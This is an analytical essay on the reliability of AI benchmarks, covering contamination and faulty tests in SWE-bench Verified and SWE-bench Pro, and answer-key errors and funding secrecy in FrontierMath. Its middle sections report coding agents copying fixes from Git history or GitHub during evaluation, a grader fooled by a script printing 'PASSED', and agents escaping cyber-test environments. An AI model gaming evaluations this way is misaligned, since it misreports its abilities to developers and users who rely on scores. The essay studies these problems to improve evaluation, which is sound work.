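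OpenAI had warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, so contamination should have been no surprise. Press (2026), a co-author of the original SWE-bench, rejects the idea that public data makes such a benchmark invalid. He points out that scores start near 0%, which they wouldn't if models had memorized the answers. This is a good argument about the first models tested on a benchmark, but it is weaker for models trained years later, after people have copied and discussed the tasks widely online.

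### SWE-bench Pro and the first objections

OpenAI recommended that developers report scores on SWE-bench Pro while it worked on its own new evaluations. Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, had built this benchmark to avoid the known problems of SWE-bench. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, with fixes that average 107 lines of code across four files. Scale published 731 of the tasks and held back 858 similar ones to test for overfitting later. The remaining 276 come from startups' private code.

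Scale starts with two consecutive saved versions of a project, where the newer one fixes a fault or adds a feature. It separates the changes to the tests from all the other changes, which become the gold patch. The new tests must fail on the old version and pass once the gold patch is applied. Engineers then build a working environment, run the tests several times to remove any that give inconsistent results, and drop tests that are too broad or irrelevant.

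Scale's staff also rewrote each task description given to the model, added a list of requirements based on the tests, and named the functions and classes that the tests depended on. With these changes, the task text for pylint-4551 would have included the required function name, `get_annotation`. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the added detail may make tasks too prescriptive, and that a correct solution can still fail the original tests.

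SWE-bench Pro's protection against contamination is partly legal. Its public tasks come from projects under "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage companies from training on the tasks, but the code is still public, so the protection depends on how cautious companies are. OpenAI's probe found that contamination was rarer and milder than on SWE-bench Verified and that no model reproduced a complete fix, which gives the design some support. But OpenAI mentioned no comparable review of the tests when it recommended the benchmark. Two weeks earlier, Scale AI had recorded in the change log of the benchmark's code repository, *SWE-Bench Pro*, the removal of some tests that were outdated or included by mistake.

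One outsider objected the day after the recommendation, having used Claude to help audit 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, requires that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but its tests always supply an email address. Scale's process for selecting failing tests can easily pick lenient ones like these. If a programmer changes how a function is called and updates an old test to match, the test fails on the old version and passes on the new one without checking the new feature.

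The same audit found a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, in which the original programmer had mistakenly made the "is not one of" operator behave exactly like "is one of". The project later corrected this, but the task's tests still require the wrong behaviour, so a model that follows the instructions fails. Another outsider later audited the whole set and judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, then reported the problem to Scale's repository and got no reply.

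### The retraction

OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, on 8 July 2026. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken. In the other, five engineers read each task and together identified 249 as broken.

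The two reviews counted 200 and 249 broken tasks, all from the same 286, so they must have agreed on at least 163. They agreed less well on what was wrong. In 74% of cases, the engineers' judgments overlapped with the kinds of fault that the agents identified. The engineers were also more likely to find several faults in one task. The faults included tests that were too strict and descriptions that were misleading or left out requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the Open Library project that called for a single space where the hidden test required two.

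OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken lies between the two counts, 27.4% and 34.1%. Both counts assume that the 445 tasks that passed the filter are sound, though the engineers never looked at them. A random sample of those tasks, mixed in with the tasks the engineers reviewed, would have shown how many faults the filter missed and how often engineers call an ordinary task broken when they are looking for faults.

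OpenAI says in the same post that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The second figure is hard to square with the audit. A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks means 587 passes, but the engineers left only 482 tasks that they did not judge broken. Even if the model solved every one of those, at least 105 of its passes were on broken tasks. The agents' smaller count gives a lower minimum:

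| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Tasks not judged broken | 531 | 482 |
| Fewest passes on broken tasks | 56 | 105 |
| Broken mainly by lenient tests | 30 | 69 |
| Fewest passes left to explain | 26 | 36 |

These are minimums, and the real numbers are almost certainly higher. If the model failed a tenth of the 482 tasks, for example, about 153 of its passes were on broken tasks.

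Lenient tests, which OpenAI calls low-coverage tests, are the simplest explanation for high scores because they let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. The true share may well be larger. The outsider with the sample of 100 often found lenient tests, and OpenAI's filter searched for signs of trouble in models' attempts, including the traces of their failures, which are fewer when models pass a task too easily.

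SWE-bench Verified has a similar problem, which OpenAI did not set out to measure in either of its reviews of the benchmark. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reports that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the benchmark's tests. The figure allows for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. Maintainers can turn down working code because it is badly written, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments as a human programmer would, so half overestimates the share of fixes that don't work. Even so, the result is a reason not to read a score of 80% as the share of real faults that a model can repair unaided.

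Unless lenient tests were also a secondary fault in other tasks, they can account for at most 69 of the 105 passes in the engineers' count. At least 36 passes were therefore on tests that a correct answer should often fail. In some of these, the model could have guessed what the test required. Most solutions fail a test that demands a certain function name, but a model that has studied the surrounding code may choose the same name as the programmer. The model may also have seen the fix in training, or found it during the run, as some coding agents have done. OpenAI's published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

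The companies suspect that memorization plays some part. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites footnotes from two launches: OpenAI warned about memorization alongside GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score, and Anthropic disclosed that its checks had flagged some problems for Claude Opus 4.7. Results on private code from startups suggest that the effect isn't overwhelming. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the private ones. The later Opus 4.6 scored 51.9% on the public tasks and 47.1% on the private ones, the latter according to a vendor's comparison page, *SWE-bench Pro*. If memorization had driven most of the increase, the gap between public and private scores should have widened considerably, but it stayed at about five points. The comparison is rough, however, because Scale has changed its harness and limits over time.

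The same page attributes the 80.3% to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in Anthropic's own harness. The best score on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, which Scale runs itself, is 61.5%, or about 450 passes, and a model could reach that without passing any broken tasks. GPT-5 scores 41.8% there at high reasoning effort, although it was also the model behind the original 23.3%. A good part of the rise that OpenAI reports therefore seems to come from harnesses and settings, and the rest comes from better models and whatever the flawed tests and contamination added.

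### Author, endorser, competitor and auditor

OpenAI had something to gain from both announcements. The Decoder suggested that it may have had a strategic reason to give up SWE-bench Verified, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better than they are. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the audit of SWE-bench Pro came out as OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. If the comparison page is right, the top score that OpenAI questioned belonged to its closest competitor.

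The findings don't look invented for that purpose. In February, OpenAI discredited a benchmark it had helped create, and its clearest case of contamination affecting a result involved its own model. In July, it had to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Anyone can confirm the complaints about pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 by reading their tests, and outsiders had reported serious faults in SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI did. OpenAI's interests more likely influenced which benchmarks it examined, and when. It had a good reason to look for unfair tests in a benchmark where its scores had stalled, and it audited the tests of SWE-bench Pro only after recommending it.

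OpenAI's method also became harder to check. It released the ratings for every task in 2024 but, as Ganhotra points out, did not publish task-by-task labels for either audit in 2026. With the list of 249 broken tasks, anyone who has a model's results could recalculate its score on the remaining 482 and see whether the ranking changes. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish a second score like this whenever part of its benchmark is cleaner than the rest.

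OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch, and it has been investing in private ones. Private tasks are less exposed to contamination, but outsiders can't check them for flaws like the one in SWE-bench Verified, where a test required a function named `get_annotation` that the task description never mentioned. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE. It didn't give results for other companies' models or say what the test contained or who had vetted it.

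Scale AI does not appear to have responded publicly to the retraction. In October 2026, Scale Labs still described SWE-bench Pro as contamination-resistant and did not mention OpenAI's audit. Press defended public benchmarks in June, before the retraction, and didn't address OpenAI by name. Scale could test part of the criticism with the 858 tasks it has not published. It built them by the same method as the public ones, so they probably have similar flaws. If leading models did much worse on them in the same harness, the most likely reason would be exposure to the public tasks.

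## Coding agents that looked up the answers, and the companies that reported it

A coding agent can pass a SWE-bench task without working out how to fix the bug, because the project's programmers already fixed it and their solution still exists. Most software projects use Git, a system that keeps every saved version of the code. A task starts from the version just before the fix, but if the environment still contains the whole history, an agent can print the fix with one command. An agent with internet access can also find the fix in the merged pull request on GitHub.

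The grader only runs tests on the finished code, so the pass rate doesn't show whether an agent solved the problem or copied the answer. Copying is also the safest way to pass, because the copied code has every name and detail that the tests check for.

An odd pattern of scores can suggest that a model has looked up the answers. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the company, which develops coding models, grew suspicious when one of them jumped to a leading score on SWE-bench Pro but showed no similar gain elsewhere. The model had in fact been looking up answers. Confirming such a suspicion requires reading the transcripts or repeating the evaluation without access to the answers.

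### What Cursor found in 731 transcripts

In June 2026, Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, published Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. The report describes an auditing agent that read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro at maximum effort. The auditor saw the task description and every step, but not whether the attempt had passed, so the result couldn't sway its judgment.

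It classified 63% of the successful attempts as retrieving the fix. In 57% of all attempts, Opus found the merged pull request or the corrected file online and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the Git history.

Cursor then reran the benchmark in a sealed environment. It replaced the Git history with a single saved version and blocked network access except to approved sites that supply software packages. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop of any model in the study.

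The 63% overstates how much the shortcut raised Opus's score. Opus scored 87.1% on 731 tasks, which is about 637 passes, and it had looked up the answers for 63% of those, or about 401. In the sealed environment it still passed about 534 tasks, only 103 fewer, so it could apparently solve around three quarters of the tasks whose answers it had looked up.

Even the 14-point drop is only a rough measure of the advantage, partly because a sealed environment also cuts off documentation that a programmer could fairly consult. Jain adds that the gap depends on the prompt, and that agents tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor also used copies of the environments made before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later versions of the code from the history. Jain doesn't report how often people agreed with the auditing agent, but the drop in scores doesn't depend on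 its judgments.

Sealing the environment substantially changed how the models compared. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering more programming languages, Opus 4.8 led the older Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the ordinary environment, with both at maximum effort. In the sealed environment the lead fell to 6.0 points, so more than half of the apparent progress disappeared. Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth to last among the 18 combinations of model and effort level, and OpenAI's models lost between 1 and 4 points.

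### Three ways to deal with the leak

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, had found the same problem by April 2026, while preparing to add SWE-bench Pro to its public dashboard. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from CAIS, links to transcripts of agents using the Git history and the network to find fixes. CAIS's patch hides the history until grading and blocks five GitHub addresses. CAIS warned that stronger models might get around it. The patch leaves openings, since the history stays on the same machine in a hidden folder and agents can still reach other websites that host code.

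With the patch in place, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, compared with the 53.4% Anthropic had reported, and Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, compared with a reported 51.6%. The harnesses differed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the similarity suggests that looked-up answers added little to the published scores. Cursor's results support this for Opus 4.6, which lost less than a point in the sealed environment.

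In mid-June, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, removed SWE-bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index because some models had copied solutions from the Git history. It replaced it with DeepSWE, a new benchmark from the data company Datacurve. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, at 73. Claude Fable 5 took first place with 77. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on the SWE-bench Pro part of the index. The new ranking can't show how much the copying had affected the old one, because the tasks and the grader changed at the same time.

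The index has since changed how it handles lookups. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* explains that agents keep their internet access on its current set of coding tasks, but software and a judge model check the transcripts, and a looked-up solution scores zero. Agents can then work under realistic conditions, but they get no credit for looking up an answer they could have worked out. If Cursor had scored Opus 4.8 this way, only 236 of its 637 passes would have counted, for a score of 32%, because Opus often looked up solutions when it could. It scored 73.0% in the sealed environment, where it had to work without them.

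Although its leaderboard page doesn't mention the problem, Scale AI confirmed it in October 2026, when it published a repaired version of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, or 68%, not far below the three quarters that Cursor's figures imply.

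Scale now lets the agent's environment connect only to the model. It also grades the agent's changes in a fresh copy of the environment. Previously, the grader ran on the same machine the agent had just used, so a test script that replaced Python with a program printing "PASSED" earned full marks without changing the project's code. Other benchmarks are vulnerable too. In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley reported that an agent could get high scores on eight prominent agent benchmarks without solving the tasks. In cyber evaluations, some agents have got out of the test environment and into real computer systems.

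How often agents look for answers varies a lot. When Scale left the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, far less often than Opus 4.8 did in Cursor's audit. The model, the prompt and the harness could each explain some of the difference.

### When the grader is wrong

Datacurve published an audit of SWE-bench Pro's graders when it launched its own benchmark, DeepSWE, in May 2026. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten combinations of model and settings attempt each task three times. A language model then judged whether each solution worked. VentureBeat reports that SWE-bench Pro's graders accepted 8.5% of the wrong solutions and rejected 24% of the correct ones. For DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%.

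A wrong solution that passes is a false positive, and a correct one that fails is a false negative. If the true score is the share of tasks a model really solves, then

observed score = true score × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true score) × false-positive rate

A model that really solves 80% of the tasks would score 0.8 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.085 = 0.625, or 62.5%, on SWE-bench Pro. The first term is the share of correct solutions that the grader accepts, and the second is the share of wrong ones that it accepts.

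| True score | Observed on SWE-bench Pro | Observed on DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 42.3% | 49.6% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| 100% | 76.0% | 98.9% |

Grading errors also shrink the measured gap between models. Two models with true scores of 70% and 80% would score only 6.75 points apart on SWE-bench Pro.

The formula works only if the false-negative rate is a share of correct solutions and the false-positive rate is a share of wrong ones, as VentureBeat words them. If Datacurve meant shares of all attempts, observed scores would be 15.5 points too low on average (24 minus 8.5), and the model with a true score of 80% would show 64.5%.

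The rates also can't be the same for every model. With a false-negative rate of 24%, a perfect model would score no more than 76%, yet Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% in Cursor's ordinary environment. Looking up answers helps explain the higher score, since the original fix passes even the unfair tests. In the sealed environment, Opus 4.8 scored 73.0%, which would correspond to a true score of about 96% at the same false-negative rate. A score that high is less surprising given that the eleven systems tested on Scale's repaired benchmark scored between 87.2% and 99.4%.

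The 24% is uncertain. An unfair test tends to reject solutions from every model, so the 900 attempts on SWE-bench Pro may provide little more information than 30 independent observations. In that worst case, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 39%. The judge model can also make mistakes. But Scale's own repairs and a later audit, in which OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks broken, support the main finding that the tests reject many correct solutions.

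Scale repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded another 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the faults its audits had flagged. When they rewrote a task description, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the fix had to solve the task from the new text. Not all 480 repaired or discarded tasks had caused models to be graded wrongly, because 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, often just to run fewer unrelated tests. Another 141 tasks had tests that required something the description never stated.

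The new scores also need some caution. Opus 5 leads with 99.4%, but Scale had used the failures of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to find faulty tasks. Scale was therefore more likely to repair or remove a task that wrongly failed one of those models than one that wrongly failed a model outside the audit. Sealing the environment also can't stop a model from remembering a fix it saw in training.

### FrontierCode and what counts as correct

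Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, launched its own replacement benchmark on 8 June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by open-source maintainers, who spent more than 40 hours on each. That is over 6,000 hours in total, about fifteen times what Scale's engineers spent checking flagged faults.

The benchmark measures whether a maintainer would accept the change into the project. Some requirements are "blockers", and a solution that misses one scores zero. A language model adjusts tests that would otherwise be too strict so that they fit the names the agent chose. A correct solution to pylint-4551, the SWE-bench Verified task with the unmentioned function name, could then pass whatever the agent named the function. Other checks cover whether the agent's own tests detect the original bug and whether the agent changed unrelated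 files.

Cognition makes two different claims about the graders' accuracy. In its post, it first claims that FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of false positives (wrong solutions that pass) than SWE-bench Pro. It later claims 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks", this time also counting correct solutions that fail. A reader can't use either figure in the formula without the underlying rates.

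The two benchmarks also define a correct solution differently. One FrontierCode task requires a function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a longer warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text, but the solution fails because the maintainer made consistent use of the function a requirement for passing. FrontierCode is meant to reject such a solution, but rejecting it on SWE-bench Pro would be a false negative because that benchmark's tests check only behaviour.

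### Auditors with a replacement to offer

All three companies could gain from showing that SWE-bench Pro was unreliable. Cursor's post recommends private tests such as its own CursorBench, which Cursor had featured a month earlier when it announced Composer 2.5. Datacurve's DeepSWE replaced SWE-bench Pro in the Coding Agent Index, and FrontierCode replaced DeepSWE in October. That month, Artificial Analysis (2026) also gave a new version of FrontierCode 15% of the weight in its main Intelligence Index, where private tests and tests with held-out answers now make up 60% of the weight.

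Cognition's position is the most awkward because one third of the Coding Agent Index now depends on tasks that Cognition wrote and keeps private, and Artificial Analysis also uses the index to compare harnesses, including Cognition's Devin. Not long before, Cognition had followed OpenAI's recommendation and chosen SWE-bench Pro for its own coding model, as its *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* explains.

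Still, the audits contain results that the companies had little reason to invent. Cursor reported that the score of its own model, Composer, dropped the most, and it stopped treating Composer's ordinary SWE-bench Pro score as reliable. It also described its sealed environment in enough detail for others to build a similar one and test the public tasks themselves.

Datacurve went further and put DeepSWE's tasks and transcripts online, which allowed an outsider to criticise them. *Auditing DeepSWE* points to a reference solution that fails its own test. It also checked Datacurve's claim that the tasks are original, but only for one of the 113 tasks, where the claim held. Datacurve has since deleted later versions from the Git history and now grades each solution in a fresh environment, according to *DeepSWE v1.1*. Cognition has no plans to publish its tasks, so the public cannot check its 81%.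 Artificial Analysis has run Cognition's tasks, but scoring models with Cognition's tests doesn't show how often those tests are wrong.

Other evidence supports these companies' finding that agents look up fixes. CAIS, which wasn't offering a rival benchmark, published examples before any of the three launched or promoted a replacement, and Scale confirmed the problem in its own product. Dan and colleagues also cite a separate repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes. OpenAI and Scale also found tests that reject correct answers. Nobody has independently confirmed Datacurve's exact error rates, Cognition's 81% or the size of Composer's drop.

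### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would make such claims easier to check. Each published score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests contain, what its makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. It would also come with a second score for any cleaner part of the benchmark. Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks, including CursorBench, whose scores outsiders can't check.

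He worries most about a buyer who sees 70% in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model, unaware that some of the answers may have been in its training data. The buyer would also need to know what the agent could access during the test. Artificial Analysis already publishes one useful figure of this kind, the share of attempts that passed the tests but then scored zero for cheating. With an audit trail for Composer 2.5 on SWE-bench Pro, the 74.7% would have appeared next to the 54.0% from the sealed environment.

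## FrontierMath, a private benchmark funded by a developer it tests

Outsiders could find the flaws in SWE-bench Pro because many of its tasks were public, whereas almost all of FrontierMath is secret. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, has published only 12 of the original 350 mathematics problems, to keep developers from training models on the rest. But OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see most of the secret problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI announced that it had found errors in 42% of the problems, a higher share than OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro.

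### How Epoch AI checks an answer

Mathematicians wrote 300 problems for the base set, called Tiers 1–3, and 50 research-level problems for Tier 4. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* explains that a model can reason and run Python code before it submits a short Python function that returns its answer. The answer is often a whole number or an algebraic expression. The model gets one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, regardless of its reasoning.

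This makes grading quick, but the score depends entirely on the answer key. If the key is wrong, a model gets the point for repeating the author's mistake and loses it for a correct answer, even one backed by a flawless proof. A missing assumption in the question can also lead to a correct answer being marked wrong, because the model may solve a different problem from the one the author intended.

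Because the problems aren't online, models can safely search the web during a test, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. But Epoch AI has to send each question to whichever company serves the model. For data security, it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through another host, Fireworks. So many requests failed that Epoch AI scored the model on a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

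### Who paid and who can see the problems

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming its sponsor. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 25% on the benchmark, where other models had scored about 2%. Epoch AI published a new version of its paper the same day, thanking OpenAI for its support.

*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about the funding. They had signed non-disclosure agreements and followed instructions not to email about the problems, so most assumed that Epoch AI would keep their work to itself. TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) cites Carina Hong, who said that six contributors did not know about OpenAI's exclusive access.

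Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It said that OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI can test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November launch and received only shortly before the o3 announcement.

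The contract explains only part of the silence, because Epoch AI was free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for their work and told only some of them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI called this a mistake and wrote that the organization should have made openness with the mathematicians a condition of the deal.

OpenAI also commissioned harder problems, which became Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the access to the private problems in the original version:

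| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| OpenAI has the problem and its solution | 237 | 28 |
| OpenAI has only the problem | 53 | 0 |
| OpenAI has neither | 0 | 20 |

No other developer has access to any of them. A LessWrong commenter estimated from Epoch AI's job advertisements that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. For that, OpenAI got a difficult test it could run whenever it liked and a respected name to put beside its scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 for science and math*, for example, advertises a record 40.3% on Tiers 1–3.

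### What OpenAI promised

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. An OpenAI employee, quoted by the Effective Altruism Forum user bruce, said that OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after it fixed o3's training data, and had looked at the scores only after choosing the final version of the model. If that is accurate, the problems can't have influenced o3, but the statement doesn't cover later models.

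Several LessWrong users wanted the promise in writing. One of the contributors replied that a written promise wouldn't reassure them much, because outsiders might be unable to check it and companies often train on data without noticing.

Other critics worried about what OpenAI could do without breaking its promise. A company with its own copy of a test can try it on dozens of small experimental models and keep whichever training methods raise the score. The benchmark then helps shape the model even though no problem enters the training data. Rivals can't do this with FrontierMath. The objection mattered most to people who had hoped to help warn about dangerous AI and didn't want to speed up its development.

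The 25% was also hard to reproduce. The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own test. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more computing power, or that the scores may differ because OpenAI ran an earlier set of 180 problems. OpenAI had also tested a different version of o3 from the one it released. Given these differences, the gap isn't evidence that o3 was trained on the answers.

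### What the held-out problems can show

In his first reply to the critics, Besiroglu mentioned a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, clarified that the set was still being developed and that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for OpenAI's score until it had independently tested o3 on it.

Once the set existed, Epoch AI could compare a model's results on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its results on the others. These are the Tier 4 results for three OpenAI models:

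| Model | Solutions available to OpenAI | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | 3 of 28 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 of 28 | 10 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 of 28 | 11 of 20 |

A model that had memorised solutions should do better in the first column, but all three did worse. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concludes from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there is "no evidence of over-fitting". That is right, but the comparison would miss a modest advantage if the held-out problems are easier, as the results suggest they might be. Models from Anthropic and Google offer a better check, since neither company has seen either group of problems. If their models show the same gap, the held-out problems are probably easier. If the gap is wider for their models than for OpenAI's, OpenAI's access may have helped.

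On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the other 53. Epoch AI notes that the difference isn't statistically significant. But with so few held-out problems, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +25 percentage points, so the result is compatible with either no contamination or a good deal of it.

OpenAI has the text of those 53 problems, so it could in principle have solved them itself. No held-out set would show whether OpenAI had used FrontierMath to choose between training methods, because methods that make a model better at this kind of mathematics should raise its score on both the held-out problems and the rest.

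### The 2026 audit

Keeping problems private also doesn't protect against a wrong answer key, and there were early signs that FrontierMath's key had errors. According to systems-analysis.ru, a reference site, the original paper described a second review of 35 problems that found two wrong answers (about 6%) and six missing assumptions, so up to 23% of the reviewed problems had a fault. In January 2026, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found a fault in the grader for one Tier 4 problem and in the wording of another. It corrected both and adjusted the scores of the affected models.

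On 11 May, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid, but wanted people to check them before it published new scores. The newsletter abvx (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped find many of the errors. If so, the review may have missed problems where GPT-5.5 makes the same mistake as the problem's author.

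Version 2 followed on 12 June. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems (42%), with similar rates in Tiers 1–3 (43%) and Tier 4 (38%). The total is well above the third announced in May, so either the human reviewers found errors that the AI had missed or the AI flagged more problems later. The changelog counts errors by tier but not by type, so it doesn't show how many problems had wrong answers and how many were badly worded.

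Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher on version 2 than on version 1, while the rankings stayed similar. GPT-5.4 Pro had set records on version 1 with 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. Claude Fable 5 led version 2 with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

These scores are weak evidence of how much better Fable 5 is. Suppose every error made a problem impossible to pass. Only about 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 were sound, so even a perfect model would have scored about 57% on version 1. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% would then mean it had solved about 87% of the sound problems, the same as Fable 5's score on version 2. Some of the errors were probably less damaging, and Fable 5 may well be the stronger model. But an unknown share of the 37-point gap comes from the better answer key rather than a better model.

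The errors also affected Epoch AI's own research. In October 2025, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated how many problems existing models could solve with many more attempts. For some of the problems that seemed out of reach, the models' answers were presumably right and the answer key was wrong.

### Why the errors lasted so long

While models were weak at this kind of mathematics, their low scores helped to hide the faulty problems, because a wrong answer key looked the same as a hard problem. A model that can solve only 2% of the problems would have lost credit on about 3 of the 147 faulty ones, since it would have failed nearly all the others anyway. A model that can solve 80% could have lost credit on as many as 118.

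Few people could have noticed, either. The contributors couldn't discuss the math problems freely, and Epoch AI couldn't show them to outsiders without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI was the only other company that could check its models' answers against the key.

Publishing the problems might not have exposed the errors quickly. One of the ten public problems in Tiers 1–3 was misstated. Several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written, but Epoch AI didn't fix it until January 2026, almost eleven months after the date of the public set. The unfair test in pylint-4551 also stayed in SWE-bench Verified for a year and a half, although anyone could read it. But an outsider, with help from Claude, found serious faults in SWE-bench Pro within a day of OpenAI's recommendation. If all of FrontierMath had been public, people would probably have found many of its errors the same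 way before May 2026, once models were strong enough. By then the problems would also have been available for training.

A small outside audit would have prevented that. At an error rate of 42%, a random sample of 20 problems would contain about eight faulty ones, with roughly a 1 in 50,000 chance of containing none. But the reviewers would need plenty of time. At that rate, the second review of 35 problems should have found about 15 faulty ones, but it found at most eight. Epoch AI was still adding problems then, so the sample may have been better than the finished benchmark, but the reviewers probably missed some errors too.

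### Secret questions, public methods

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues separate a benchmark's content (the questions, answer key and scoring rules) from its design (what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so). They compare benchmarks by how public each part is. Stanford's HELM publishes both, while Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards keep the content secret and reveal much less of the design. Truong and colleagues recommend secret content with a public design, and consider the SAT, the American college admissions test, a good model.

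One argument for keeping benchmark questions secret comes from economics. An evaluator sets a test, and a developer then decides how to prepare for it. If the developer knows the questions, the easiest way to prepare is to fit the model to them, whereas a hidden test rewards more general improvement. This argument assumes that the questions are hidden from every developer, but one developer has access to FrontierMath's.

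FrontierMath isn't among their examples, but it comes fairly close to their ideal. Epoch AI publishes its prompt, its code, sample problems and transcripts of models working on them. None of this revealed the errors, because the answer key is secret. For the SAT, outside specialists also regularly review the questions and how test takers perform on them. A secret benchmark needs a similar review, even if its design is public.

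PeerBench, which Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose and have built as a prototype, tries to supply that kind of review. A contributor writes a secret test and registers a hash, or digital fingerprint, of it. Each registered model takes the test once. At least three reviewers see small random parts of it as images, which are harder to copy, and rate its quality from −1 to 2. The test then counts towards a model's score with

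weight = max(0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation / 100))

where reputation is the contributor's record on earlier tests. A test rated 2 from a contributor with a reputation of 100 has a weight of 1.7. A test rated −1 has a weight of zero, however good the contributor's reputation. When a test retires, PeerBench publishes it with the models' answers, and anyone can check it against the hash.

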